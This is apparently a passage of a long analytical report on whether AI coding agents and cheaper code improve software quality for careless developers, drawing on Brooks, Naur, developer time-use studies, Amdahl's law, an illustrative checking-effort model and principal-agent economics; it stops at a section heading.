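# Does cheaper code make better software? AI coding tools and people who do not care about quality

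## The claim, and the steps by which software is made

AI coding tools are programs that write software. Some complete a line of code while a developer types it, and others take a request in plain English and return a working program. They run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These tools have made code very cheap to produce, but many experienced developers doubt that they have made software much better. In their view, software goes wrong because people misjudge what to build, lack the time to understand it, or do not care enough whether it works, and cheaper code does not fix these problems.

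Pedro Tavares makes one version of this argument in *Writing Code Was Never The Bottleneck* (2025). Tavares writes that code review, teaching colleagues how a system works, testing, debugging and coordinating people slow software work down because they take "thought, shared understanding, and sound judgment". Language models leave all of that work in place, and they send more code to the same reviewers and maintainers, who often cannot tell whether the person submitting it understood it. Tavares concludes that adding software is coming to take almost no effort, while understanding, testing and trusting it takes more effort than ever.

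The people in Tavares's essay lack time and shared understanding, but none of them is careless. Other writers say that what is missing is care. In *Build to Last*, Howard (2025) reports a conversation with Chris Lattner, the creator of the Swift programming language. Lattner told him that a team has to understand its own code and also needs people "to actually give a damn". Lattner uses AI tools, estimates the gain at 10 to 20%, and thinks he uses them well because he cares about code quality. He worries about engineers who make no attempt to understand the problem, pay for some model output and hope it works.

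*The Problem is Defining the Problem; The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Caring* (Hon, 2026) quotes Iris Meredith, who spent a week with a coding tool called opencode and concluded that using such tools is more relaxed than writing code by hand only "if you don't care about results at all". Meredith found that once you want a specific result, using them is more finicky than doing the job yourself. Dan Hon partly agrees. Hon thinks some experts clearly do benefit, but they are people who can decide what "well" means for the task, which is a rare skill.

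### Three claims

These writers are mostly on the same side, and it is easy to run their arguments together. There are at least three claims here, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Writing code is not what limits software work.
2. Cheaper code does not raise the quality of software made by people who do not care about quality.
3. AI tools widen the gap between people who care and people who do not.

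The claim that writing code is not the bottleneck is much older than AI tools. Rob Bowley's *Coding has never been the bottleneck* traces it to the computing pioneer Maurice Wilkes, who realised in the late 1940s that he would spend much of the rest of his life finding errors in his own programs. In 1986 Fred Brooks, who had worked on large IBM systems, argued that better tools remove only the difficulties that come from languages and machines, not the difficulty of understanding a problem and deciding how the software should behave. By 2009 there was a sticker that read "Typing is not the bottleneck".

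As that history shows, people had been making the claim for decades by 2018. *Writing code was hard, actually*, by the software company Promptless, is therefore wrong to call it revisionism on the ground that nobody was making it then. Promptless has a better argument, which is that companies competed for software engineers for thirty years and kept raising their pay, which is odd if the work was easy. But those engineers also did the designing, testing and debugging, so their pay doesn't show which part was scarce. A task can also be hard without being the one that delays the rest. Bowley concedes that coding speed can limit a small team or an early experiment, and an essay on the website of the programming project htmx grants that coding "was at least part of the problem". The claim would be in doubt if writing code turned out to fill most of developers' time, or if a fall in its cost produced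 a roughly proportional increase in finished software.

The claim about people who do not care would be refuted if developers who check very little started using the tools and their users then met fewer faults. This could happen even if those developers cared no more than before, provided that the tool's default quality (the quality of its output when nobody checks or improves it) was higher than the quality of what they used to write by hand. The argument about bottlenecks doesn't rule this out. Dan Luu reports a pattern that fits the claim in *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*: it takes less effort than ever to reach a given standard of quality, yet software seems worse than ever. But that is one engineer's impression, and things would look much the same if careful developers had run out of time.

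Testing the claim about a widening gap requires measurements of both groups. Lattner (2026) comes close to this claim in *The Claude C Compiler* when he writes that AI "amplifies both good and bad structure". He expects these tools to produce better software if people put more effort into design. The claim allows for careless developers to improve, but it fails if they improve as much as careful ones, perhaps because the tools pull everybody towards the same decent standard. Meredith's experience, if it is typical, makes the claim harder to support, because people who want a specific result would gain little from the tools and the gap could widen only if careless developers got worse.

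### Care, judgement and time

In this report, *care* means how much of the harm from a fault a developer or firm counts as its own loss. It shows in the effort they spend to prevent faults. A firm that expects a lawsuit if it leaks customer data may care a great deal about security in this sense, while a developer who loves programming may care very little about an error that only strangers will meet. *I still care about the code* (2025), a memo from the consultancy Thoughtworks, says that developers become more responsible when they are on call, meaning that they must respond when the system fails. Being on call doesn't change their skills, but it makes more of the harm fall on them.

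*Judgement* is the ability to tell what is worth building and whether a piece of work is good. A person can have it and not use it. Lattner told Howard about a senior engineer who received a bug report, let an AI agent work on it and submitted the result. The fix removed the symptom but was so wrong that accepting it would have made the product much worse. Lattner said the engineer was well able to see this but had not put in the thought. A team can also try hard and still judge badly what is worth building. *Code has always been the easy part* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a team at Etsy, the online marketplace, that spent two years on a rewrite in pursuit of two elegant but incompatible designs and shipped no new feature to customers in that time.

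Lack of time is a third cause of faults, and from outside it looks like lack of care. Hon describes a hospital toilet door with a lock so confusing that it needs a sign to explain it, and blames a purchase in which nobody thought about how the door should work. Hon then qualifies this, saying that people do care but that being able to act on it at work is a luxury. A developer with thirty changes to inspect in one afternoon is in the same position. More hours would help that developer, but not a colleague who cannot recognise a bad design, or one who can and does not mind. A fault in finished software does not show which of the three causes was responsible, so a lot of the evidence about AI tools is hard to interpret.

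### One change, from idea to user

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when they press the "pay" button twice. Before anyone writes code to fix this, someone has to notice the problem and use their judgement to decide that it should come before the forty other things on the list. The team would describe the problem in an "issue" on GitHub, a website where developers work on shared projects, and assign it to a developer, who might fix it with a dozen lines of code.

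The next step is *checking*, the effort an author spends on reading, testing and correcting a change before handing it on. For example, the author might ask whether the fix still works if the second press comes from another browser tab, or if the first payment failed. Other people may never learn whether the author considered these cases.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of GitHub developers, sets out the standard names for the remaining steps. The developer saves the work as a *commit*, a described set of changes that the team can later undo. A *pull request* then proposes adding the change to the project's main code. In *review*, someone else inspects the change and may ask for corrections. To *merge* the change is to accept it into the main code. Later, the team packages the code as a *release*, with a version number and a list of what has changed.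 Customers use the software, and pay for it once, only after it is released.

A well-run firm follows all of these steps. On a one-person project, the author can go from idea to release in an hour with no review, and a reviewer in a hurry can approve a pull request unread. Demirer and colleagues build an economic model of these steps in which AI output that needs review has no value until a human has reviewed it. This assumption is sensible for firms that enforce their rules, but it fits poorly for people who do not care about quality, because they are the most likely to release the output without review.

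Software quality also has two meanings. *External quality* is how well the software serves its users, including whether it works and is secure, fast and useful. The double charge is a failure of external quality. *Internal quality* is how easily developers can understand and change the code. It affects whether the shop's next developer needs a day or a month to add a new kind of card. Martin Fowler's *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (2019) distinguishes the two by whether customers can perceive them, and argues that internal quality soon saves more work than it takes.

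The programmer Simon Willison, in *Writing code is cheap now*, gives a longer list of what makes code good, and most of it falls on one side or the other. On one side, the code should work, solve the right problem and cope with errors. On the other, it should be simple and have tests and documentation. One item, "We know the code works," fits neither side. Two identical programs can differ in this, because it depends on what their makers have done to check them. Willison argues that new code has become almost free, but good code has not.

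### The tools, and who reads the code

*Autocomplete* suggests code while the developer types. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used autocomplete tool based on a language model, came out in June 2022. Autocomplete speeds up writing the dozen lines of the payment fix but doesn't change any other step.

*Coding agents* go further. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines an agent as software that runs "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent's tools include one for running the code it has just written, so it can read the error message and try again. From early 2025 developers could have an agent do this while they watched. It would find the shop's payment code, edit several files and run the tests, and the developer would approve or reject the changes as they came.

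Other agents work alone. A developer assigns an issue to the agent that GitHub introduced in May 2025, and it starts up on a remote machine, makes the changes, tests them and opens a draft pull request. The same product can often work either way, as Demirer and colleagues point out, so the two modes differ mainly in the size of the task and how closely a person supervises it. Van Eyck (2026) writes in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026* that agents at the frontier of the industry were by then opening more pull requests than humans.

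App builders such as Lovable and Bolt.new turn a description into a finished web application for people who do not program. Demirer and colleagues leave these tools out of their data, and so does *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), another study of developers on GitHub. Both studies therefore omit the people with the least training in judging code.

With agents, a developer can produce software without reading its code. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this *vibe coding*, in which you have the model write the code and "forget that the code even exists". Many people now use the term for any programming with AI, but Willison objects to that. *Writing about Agentic Engineering Patterns* (Willison, 2026) puts *agentic engineering* at the other end of the scale, where professionals use agents to amplify expertise they already have.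 Willison considers vibe coding fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its maker, but "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people rely on. This distinction depends on who bears the harm, as does the definition of care.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (May 2026) admits that the line between the two has begun to blur. Willison no longer reads every line that agents write, even for software in real use, and finds that the agent gets routine jobs right, such as fetching data from a database and returning it in a standard format. Willison compares this to relying on another team's work in a large company, where you read the documentation and look at the code only when something breaks. The comparison makes Willison uncomfortable, because a team has a reputation to lose and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does not. Each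 time unread code turns out fine, it also becomes easier to trust the agent when it is wrong.

This makes carelessness harder to identify. Willison feels guilty about the unread code, which suggests some concern for quality, but an observer who recorded only whether developers read their code would count Willison as a vibe coder. Reading is also only one way to check code. Luu has seen a process with heavy testing and no review produce better software than any process that relied on review. A hundred commits, thorough tests and good documentation used to be decent evidence that somebody had taken care over a project. Willison can now produce a project like that in half an hour, and cannot tell by looking, even with personal projects, whether it is as good as one made with real care. Willison instead looks for signs that somebody, even if only the author, has used the software every day for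 two weeks.

Willison still thinks expertise matters. In *Lenny's Podcast* (2026), recorded that November, Willison said that typing out code is the only engineering skill that is fading, and had trouble imagining a non-specialist making software good enough for other people to use. This doubt is about judgement, which a non-specialist may lack even while caring a great deal about quality.

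## How much of the work is writing code

Two essays from the 1980s supply most of the theory behind the claim that writing code is not the bottleneck. They contain little data, but both explain how a team could write code quickly and still make slow progress.

### Brooks and Naur

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential ones, which belong to the software itself, and accidental ones, which come from languages and machines. The essence of a program is a set of interlocking concepts: the data, the relationships within it and the procedures that act on it. These stay the same in any programming language. In the online shop, deciding what should happen when a customer presses "pay" in two browser tabs is essential work, while expressing that decision in a language the server can run is accidental work.

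Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part would always be hard. Software is complex because programmers merge similar parts, so the parts that remain are all different. It has to conform to rules that other people chose arbitrarily, such as a bank's format for payments. Successful software keeps changing because users find new uses for it and it stays in use longer than the machines that first ran it. It is also invisible. An architect can spot a mistake on a floor plan, but describing a program takes several overlapping diagrams, none of which shows the whole.

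Brooks then looked at the tools that had helped most. Most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, with raising productivity at least fivefold. Time-sharing let programmers work with the computer directly instead of handing in a job and waiting for the result. Both tools removed accidental difficulties, so their gains could not be repeated. A project's total time is the sum of the time each task takes multiplied by how often it comes up. Eliminating accidental tasks cannot make the work ten times faster unless they fill more than nine-tenths of that total. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, but he offered no measurements.

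In the essay, Brooks doubted that computers would ever write ordinary programs from a statement of the problem, because in most cases people would have to specify the method of solution too. Coding agents now work out the method themselves on a wide range of tasks. But someone still has to state the problem, and Brooks's main point was that the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

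Brooks expected expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the 1980s, to help most by giving inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones, because the gap between the best practice and the average was so wide. A tool like that could improve the work of people who put in no extra effort. So Brooks's argument against miracle tools, the most famous one, doesn't rule out a tool with high default quality.

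*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' theory of how the program solves the problem at hand, rather than the program itself. Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. The developer who fixed the double charge knows which other fixes would have failed and what would break if a colleague simplified this one, and very little of that knowledge is in the code.

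Naur's argument starts from the fact that programs have to change. Naur describes programmers who ran installations of a large system and, despite full documentation and guidance from the producer's staff, regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's own fault-finding programmers easily solved. Naur concluded that adapting and correcting a large program depends on knowledge held by people who work on it continuously. Naur calls this knowledge the program's theory, and says a program dies when the team that has it breaks up. The program may keep running and giving useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

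If Naur is right, developers used to both write the program's text and build a theory of it, and an agent takes over only the writing. Carson Gross, who wrote the htmx essay, argues that nobody understands generated code when it arrives, so people have to come to understand it by reading, which programmers generally find harder than writing. By Naur's account, a program that an agent wrote and nobody read would be dead from the first day, however well it worked. But another agent might be able to make the changes people request, a possibility that Naur's account, which describes teams of human programmers, doesn't cover.

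### How developers spend their days

Researchers have since measured how developers spend their time, mostly by asking them. Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft for *Today was a Good Day* and concluded that developers spend little time on development. *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) reprints their figures for a typical day, giving coding as 17% in a table and 15% in the text. For the 2021 study, 192 software professionals at many companies reported their time twice while working from home. Coding took 18% of their time in the first report and 20% in the second, but individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation about as large as the average.

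Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) report a lower share in *Time Warp*. In mid-2024 they asked 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the last five working days. Coding took about 11% of their time, slightly less than meetings and other communication (12%) and slightly more than debugging (9%). Design took about 6% and code review 5%. The developers said they would spend about 20% of an ideal week coding. Only 8% of the people invited completed the survey, and a security push at Microsoft may have made the week atypical. The coding category also covered only "coding new features", while rewriting old code and writing tests were counted separately.

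Self-reports may be wrong, but *The Work Life of Developers* (Meyer, Barton and colleagues, 2018) recorded computer use directly. Monitoring software on the machines of 20 developers at four companies logged the active window every ten seconds, for 11 working days on average. Coding took 21.0% of the time and email 14.5%. The coding category included reading and navigating code, so writing code took less than 21.0%. But another 12% of the time went on remote sessions that the researchers could not classify, and some of it was probably coding.

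Industry surveys fall in the same range. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the market research firm IDC in which developers spent 16% of their time on application development. Atlassian's *Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025) also puts coding at 16%, and adds that coding is not a point of friction for developers. Atlassian sells planning and collaboration software, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

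*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study, reports the highest of the recent figures. Developers estimated that writing code took 29% of a regular week, meetings 17%, debugging 14% and running tests 10%.

Developers did not spend most of their time writing code in any of these studies. But an older study by Perry and colleagues, which Meyer and colleagues cite, used diaries and observation and found that developers spent by far the most time on coding.

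Most of these numbers describe people who typed their code, perhaps with some help from autocomplete. Agents make the share harder to define, because "writing" becomes a mixture of giving instructions, waiting and inspecting the result. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports on surveys of professional users of AI assistants in October 2024 and April 2025, which 95 people answered both times. Among participants, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Most also reported spending less time on the other development tasks, and the balance shifted modestly towards verification. Vella and Blincoe think some of the saved time went into directing the AI and judging and correcting its output, which they call supervisory engineering work. But they asked only whether people spent more or less time, not how many hours, and agents were still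 new in April 2025.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) measures this more directly, using recordings of people vibe coding. The tool was generating code for 119 minutes, a quarter of all recorded time, and users spent 61% of those minutes just waiting. They tended to give most of their instructions early and spend the second half of a session mostly on inspection. Producing code can therefore be a minority of the work even when a machine writes all of it.

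### A ceiling on the gain

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine, turns these shares into a limit. If coding takes a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If coding takes 21% of a 40-hour week, as measured on the monitored computers, it fills 8.4 hours and everything else fills 31.6. A tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts the 8.4 hours to about 0.8, so the week's work takes 32.4 hours and the developer is 1.23 times as fast. However much faster the tool makes coding, the other 31.6 hours remain, so the developer can never be more than 40/31.6, or 1.27, times as fast.

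| Source of the share | *s* | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 11% | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Atlassian | 16% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Meyer and colleagues (monitored computers) | 21% | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* | 29% | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.41 |

Brooks's nine-tenths rule is the same calculation with *s* at 0.9, which gives a ceiling of exactly ten. Lattner's estimate that AI tools make him 10 to 20% more productive also fits the table, though it is only one person's estimate.

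The ceiling applies only to a tool that speeds up coding and nothing else, which is a fair description of early autocomplete but not of an agent. In August 2026, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues) asked Microsoft developers what AI now let them do at work that they couldn't do before, and analysed 331 answers. About 35% of the answers mentioned understanding or learning things faster, such as how an unfamiliar codebase is organised. One developer had finished a 90-page document, including its review, in two days instead of two weeks. In the 2026 field study, the shares for writing code, debugging and running tests add up to 53%, so the ceiling for a tool that speeds up all three is 2.14 rather than 1.41.

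The remaining work can also grow. A programmer at Three Dots Labs, in *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, describes a feature that looked simple but ended up with 50,000 lines of generated code, which were much harder to review than 50,000 lines written by a human. If the 8.4 hours of coding disappear but the developer spends four extra hours a week reading what the agent wrote, the gain falls from 1.27 to 1.12. Surveys of time saved can miss this kind of extra work. The one in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked people only about the hours that their own tools had saved or added, which leaves out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

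I would not put much weight on any single number in the table.

The shares vary widely between people and between definitions of coding, but all four rows support the conclusion that faster coding alone cannot double what these developers get done.

### Was coding ever the constraint?

Promptless also disputes the claim that coding was never the hard part. It argues that building a machine that can write code took decades of research and billions of dollars, and nobody spends that much to automate something trivial. When engineers build a robot that welds car frames, people say they have solved a hard problem, not that welding was always easy. This is a good defence of programmers' skill but a weaker answer to the claim about bottlenecks, because welding can be very difficult even in a car factory where the paint shop limits output.

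Bowley replies in *Coding has never been the bottleneck* with examples from the history of software. In 1993 Steve McConnell's textbook *Code Complete* argued from a wide range of studies that the main causes of cost and delay were defects found late, most of which began in requirements and design. In 2000 the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky warned that teams lose time when they commit decisions to code too early. Bowley argues that even with punched cards, writing a program was quick compared with finding out whether it worked, because the results came back hours or days later.

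McConnell's evidence is the strongest because it rests on studies rather than one practitioner's experience. The punched cards are weaker support for Bowley. That delay came from the machines, so it was accidental in Brooks's sense, and time-sharing removed it. Brooks credits time-sharing with a major improvement in productivity and quality, so a better tool did relieve a serious constraint, though that constraint wasn't typing. Perry's finding that coding took the most time is also hard to reconcile with Bowley's claim that coding has never been the field's governing bottleneck. Gross's more modest view, that coding was a part of the problem that has since shrunk, fits the record better.

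### The projects nobody began

Time-use studies also miss work that nobody started. If a firm turns down every project whose programming would cost more than the result is worth, its developers' timesheets might show 15% of the week spent coding, but that figure would cover only the projects the firm accepted.

Brooks gives an example, though he doesn't draw this conclusion from it. In 1960, the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s, buyers of $50,000 office machines could not, so they changed their payroll procedures to suit a standard package. They spent no time coding because a custom program cost too much. But that price covered design and testing as well as code, so cheaper coding alone might not have changed their minds.

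One developer surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues had web portals that needed about 80 hours of tedious manual updates, which the developer would never have done. Writing a script would have taken perhaps 30 hours, still too much to justify. With AI it took one hour. Overall, 12.7% of the answers described work that people could already have done but had never started, and another 24.2% described work for which they had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity. These are shares of answers, not of working time, and the question invited people to think of such cases.

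Anthropic found something similar among its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened. The figure is rough, because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had people choose between bands 20 percentage points wide, and because it is hard to know what you would have done without a tool you use every day. Much of the extra work was experiments and nice-to-have tools. This is unsurprising, since people had usually left these jobs undone because they seemed less valuable than the ones they chose. More software of this kind can be worth having without improving the software people already rely on.

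Brooks also gives another reason the cost of code matters. He thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build, and that clients cannot specify this fully until they have tried some versions. *No Silver Bullet* therefore recommends rapid prototyping to address the essential difficulty. If building a version is how people find out what they want, cheaper code makes some of the essential work easier too. One of the Microsoft developers, who used to go with the first plausible idea, now tests three or four approaches before committing to one. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* also used agents to explore, and much of this work gave them understanding before it led to a commit, or without leading to one at all, so a count of finished code would miss that benefit.

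The claim that writing code is not the bottleneck therefore holds up well for developers at established companies, who spend most of their time on other work. It is much less convincing for the script that wasn't worth 30 hours to write, or for a person with a good idea who could not program. Demirer and colleagues followed the extra code through to releases to try to find out whether it turns into finished software.

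Prototypes help only people who are willing to learn from them. Brooks describes a prototype as a program that performs the main functions of the intended system but typically makes no attempt to handle exceptions or invalid input. A shop that wants to know whether customers like its new payment page can learn a lot from one in an afternoon. But the same prototype will look finished to an owner who doesn't care what happens after the sale, even though it doesn't handle exceptions such as a customer pressing "pay" twice.

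## How much checking a developer chooses to do when code is cheap

An owner who mistakes a prototype for a finished payment page has in effect decided not to check it. This may be sensible for the owner, because checking takes time and prevents only some faults, and whoever decides how much to check may bear very little of the harm when a fault gets through. A small model of this decision helps show when cheaper code would leave careless people's software as faulty as before. The model is only an illustration, and its round numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

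### A model of checking

Suppose that a change to the shop's code has a probability *p*₀ of containing a serious fault if nobody checks it. A tool with high default quality has a low *p*₀. Checking removes faults, but each hour removes fewer than the one before, because the obvious ones go first. After *h* hours, the probability that the change is still faulty is

*p*₀ · exp(−*k* · *h*)

where *k* stands for how effective the checking is. When *k* is 1, each hour gets rid of about 63% of the remaining risk.

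A fault that reaches customers does *H* dollars of harm, and the developer counts a share *c* of that harm as a personal loss. This share is the developer's care. It is 1 for someone who minds the customers' losses as much as their own, and 0 for someone who does not mind them at all. An hour of checking costs the developer *w* dollars. The developer picks the number of hours that minimises the expected loss plus the cost of checking:

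*c* · *H* · *p*₀ · exp(−*k* · *h*) + *w* · *h*

It pays to go on for as long as the next minute of checking prevents more loss than it costs. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the developer stops when the fault rate has fallen to

*w* / (*k* · *c* · *H*)

If *k* · *p*₀ · *c* · *H* is no greater than *w*, even the first minute of checking is not worthwhile, so the developer does none and the fault rate stays at *p*₀.

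Suppose *p*₀ is 20%, *k* is 1, *H* is $10,000 and *w* is $100. A fully careful developer, with *c* at 1, checks each change for about three hours, which reduces the fault rate to 1%. A fourth hour would cost $100 and prevent only about $63 of expected harm, so even this developer accepts the remaining faults. A careless developer, with *c* at 0.04, counts only $400 of the $10,000. The developer's expected personal loss from an unchecked change is $80, less than the $100 cost of an hour's checking, so the developer checks nothing and 20% of the changes are faulty. Anyone who counts less than 5% of the harm also checks nothing.

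The cost of writing code does not appear in these formulas. If a tool makes code cheaper and affects nothing else, both developers check each change as much as before but make more changes. If output rises from 10 changes a month to 30, the careless developer's faults rise from 2 a month to 6. The careful developer's faults stay rare, but checking now takes 90 hours a month instead of 30.

| Situation | Careful: checking per change | Careful: faults a month | Careless: checking per change | Careless: faults a month |
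|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 changes a month | 3.0 hours | 0.1 | none | 2 |
| 30 changes a month | 3.0 hours | 0.3 | none | 6 |
| 30 changes, *p*₀ cut to 5% | 1.6 hours | 0.3 | none | 1.5 |
| 30 changes, *w* cut to $25 | 4.4 hours | 0.1 | 1.2 hours | 1.9 |

Ninety hours of checking is more than half of a working month, and many careful developers could not spare that much time. If this one could still spare only 30 hours, each change would get one hour, 7.4% of the changes would be faulty and customers would encounter 2.2 faults a month. That is slightly more than the careless developer caused before the tool arrived, so someone who only counted faults would conclude that the careful developer had stopped caring.

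Cheap code could also raise *w*, because a developer who is checking code can't spend that time on something else. If the developer can now build three times as many features in an hour with a coding agent, an hour of checking means giving up three times as much. With *w* at $300, the careful developer would accept a fault rate of 3%.

In the formula, the fault rate depends on *k* and *c* only through their product, so lack of care is hard to tell from lack of judgement. A developer who cares fully but is so bad at recognising faults that *k* is 0.04 would also do no checking and have a 20% fault rate. Penalising developers for their faults could get the careless one to start checking, but would have much less effect on the one who struggles to recognise them.

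### What would help a careless developer

The table's last two rows show two things that could help. One is better default quality. If *p*₀ falls to 5%, the careless developer still checks nothing, but 30 changes a month now contain 1.5 faults, fewer than the 10 changes did before. With three times the output, the number of faults falls only if *p*₀ drops below about 6.7%. The careful developer still ends up at 1%, but gets there in 1.6 hours instead of three. The ratio between their fault rates therefore shrinks from 20 to 5. That counts against the claim that AI tools widen the gap, provided that agents' unimproved code is that much better than what careless people used to write.

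In the model, developers know how good the tool is. Suppose the careful developer believes *p*₀ is 5% when it is really 20%. They will stop checking after 1.6 hours, as before, but 4% of the changes will be faulty instead of 1%. Willison described this danger, in which developers come to trust an agent because its unread code has turned out fine so far.

The other way to reduce faults is to make checking cheaper. If *p*₀ is again 20% and *w* falls to $25, perhaps because AI does part of the checking, the careless developer has reason to spend about 70 minutes checking each change. The fault rate then falls to 6.25%, without any increase in care. A tool that made each hour of checking four times as effective would reduce faults by the same amount. A small improvement would have no effect on the careless developer, who does not check at all until *w* drops below $80, whereas the careful developer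 checks more with any drop in *w*. A modest checking tool might therefore appear to work in a trial with conscientious volunteers but have no effect on careless developers, who need it most.

So the claim that cheaper code does not raise quality for people who do not care about it fails in this model if either default quality rises enough or checking becomes easy enough.

### Why decent people may count so little of the harm

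The way a firm pays and promotes its staff can lead even decent people to act as if they counted only 4% of the harm to customers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Factory workers paid a fixed sum per piece may make more pieces at the expense of quality if quality is hard to measure. If the employer finds a way to monitor quality, the workers may neglect the machines instead.

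Software has equivalents of both problems. A manager can easily count features or merged pull requests, but a fault may take months to appear and be hard to trace to one person. The code is like the shared machine, because a developer can finish a feature quickly and leave the code in a worse state for whoever works on it next. If promotion depends on the count, every hour spent checking lowers the developer's chances, while a fault does little to hurt them. A conscientious developer will still do some checking, despite the harm to their own prospects.

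Holmstrom and Milgrom show how strong this effect can be with the example of a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work is on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. On a fixed fee, the contractor willingly works up to a certain point and divides that effort however the homeowner likes. A bonus for finishing on time makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour on detail, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though lateness is easy to measure. Real contractors are unlikely to neglect detail completely, because many of them take pride in their work. But the example suggests that firms should be more wary of rewarding output now that coding agents have made the countable part of the job much easier.

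Firms could try to measure quality too, but the obvious measures are poor. *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, by Chang, describes research at Microsoft by Nachiappan Nagappan on code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Higher coverage was not the best guide to failures after release. Tests can cover 99% of the code and miss the 1% that customers use most. The company's developers did not seem surprised when Nagappan told them. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest a different remedy, which is to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. For example, a tester who writes no features has no reason to neglect testing to raise a feature count.

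A whole firm may also have little reason to care about quality if its customers cannot tell good software from bad before they pay. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed this kind of market using the example of used cars. In a dollar version of his example, owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers would value each car at one and a half times as much, but only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $1,000, owners will sell only the cars they value below $1,000. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay $1,000. If the price falls to $600, owners withdraw the better cars, and the average car still on offer is worth only $450 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades, even though every car would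 be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

A small shop owner comparing two payment systems is in a similar position. The owner can easily compare the screens and prices, but not what happens when a customer presses "pay" in two browser tabs. A supplier that spends three hours checking every change therefore cannot easily charge more than one that spends none. Akerlof notes that in such markets the rewards for good quality go mainly to sellers as a group, because each good product raises buyers' opinion of all sellers.

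I think the comparison works better for security and internal quality than for ordinary faults such as a double charge, which customers soon notice and complain about. It also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but a developer who never checked may not. Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. Each institution makes the seller bear more of the harm, so each would raise *c* in the model.

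### Methods that worked and went unused

If these explanations are right, we would expect developers to have passed up effective ways to improve quality long before AI tools existed. Test-driven development is a good case. A programmer first writes an automatic test that the program fails, such as one that presses "pay" twice and checks that the customer is charged only once, and then writes the code that makes the program pass.

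*Realizing quality improvement through test driven development* (Aranda, 2012) reviews a 2008 study by Nagappan and colleagues, which compared one team at IBM and three at Microsoft that used test-driven development with similar teams that did not. The teams that used it had 40% to 90% fewer pre-release defects for the size of their code, but they reported that initial development took 15% to 35% longer. According to a blog post by Kelly, the IBM team's defect density was 61% of its comparison team's, and the figures for the Microsoft teams working on Windows, MSN and Visual Studio were 38%, 24% and 9%.

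Nagappan told Chang that 35% more time was "huge", since it adds four months to a year's project, but that the better code made maintenance much cheaper. A team that will maintain its own product has good reason to accept the extra time, while a manager whose bonus depends on the release date has much less reason to.

These results don't show that the method would help careless teams as much. Aranda points out that the Microsoft teams chose it as a group and nobody enforced it, so we don't know whether it would have worked as well if a manager had ordered it. Teams that volunteer for extra work on quality probably care more than average, which may explain some of the difference in defects. Aranda also mentions a broader review that found moderate evidence that test-driven development improves quality, but no clear answer on whether it slows teams down. The Microsoft researchers reached a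 similar view about assertions, which are statements in the code of what should be true at a given point. Code with more assertions had fewer bugs, but the engineers who used them well tended to be experienced, and the researchers thought that requiring assertions would not work without a culture of using them.

*How Developers Engineer Test Cases* (2021) describes an earlier project that monitored 416 developers for about five months. Most of them did not really test the code they produced, and test-driven development was not widespread. They believed they spent half of their time on testing but actually spent a quarter, which suggests that many of them thought they were being careful. *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) summarises a larger study, which followed thousands of developers and found that half of them did not test. Both studies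 relied on monitoring inside the program where developers write code, so they may have missed some tests that ran elsewhere.

### Shortcuts under deadlines

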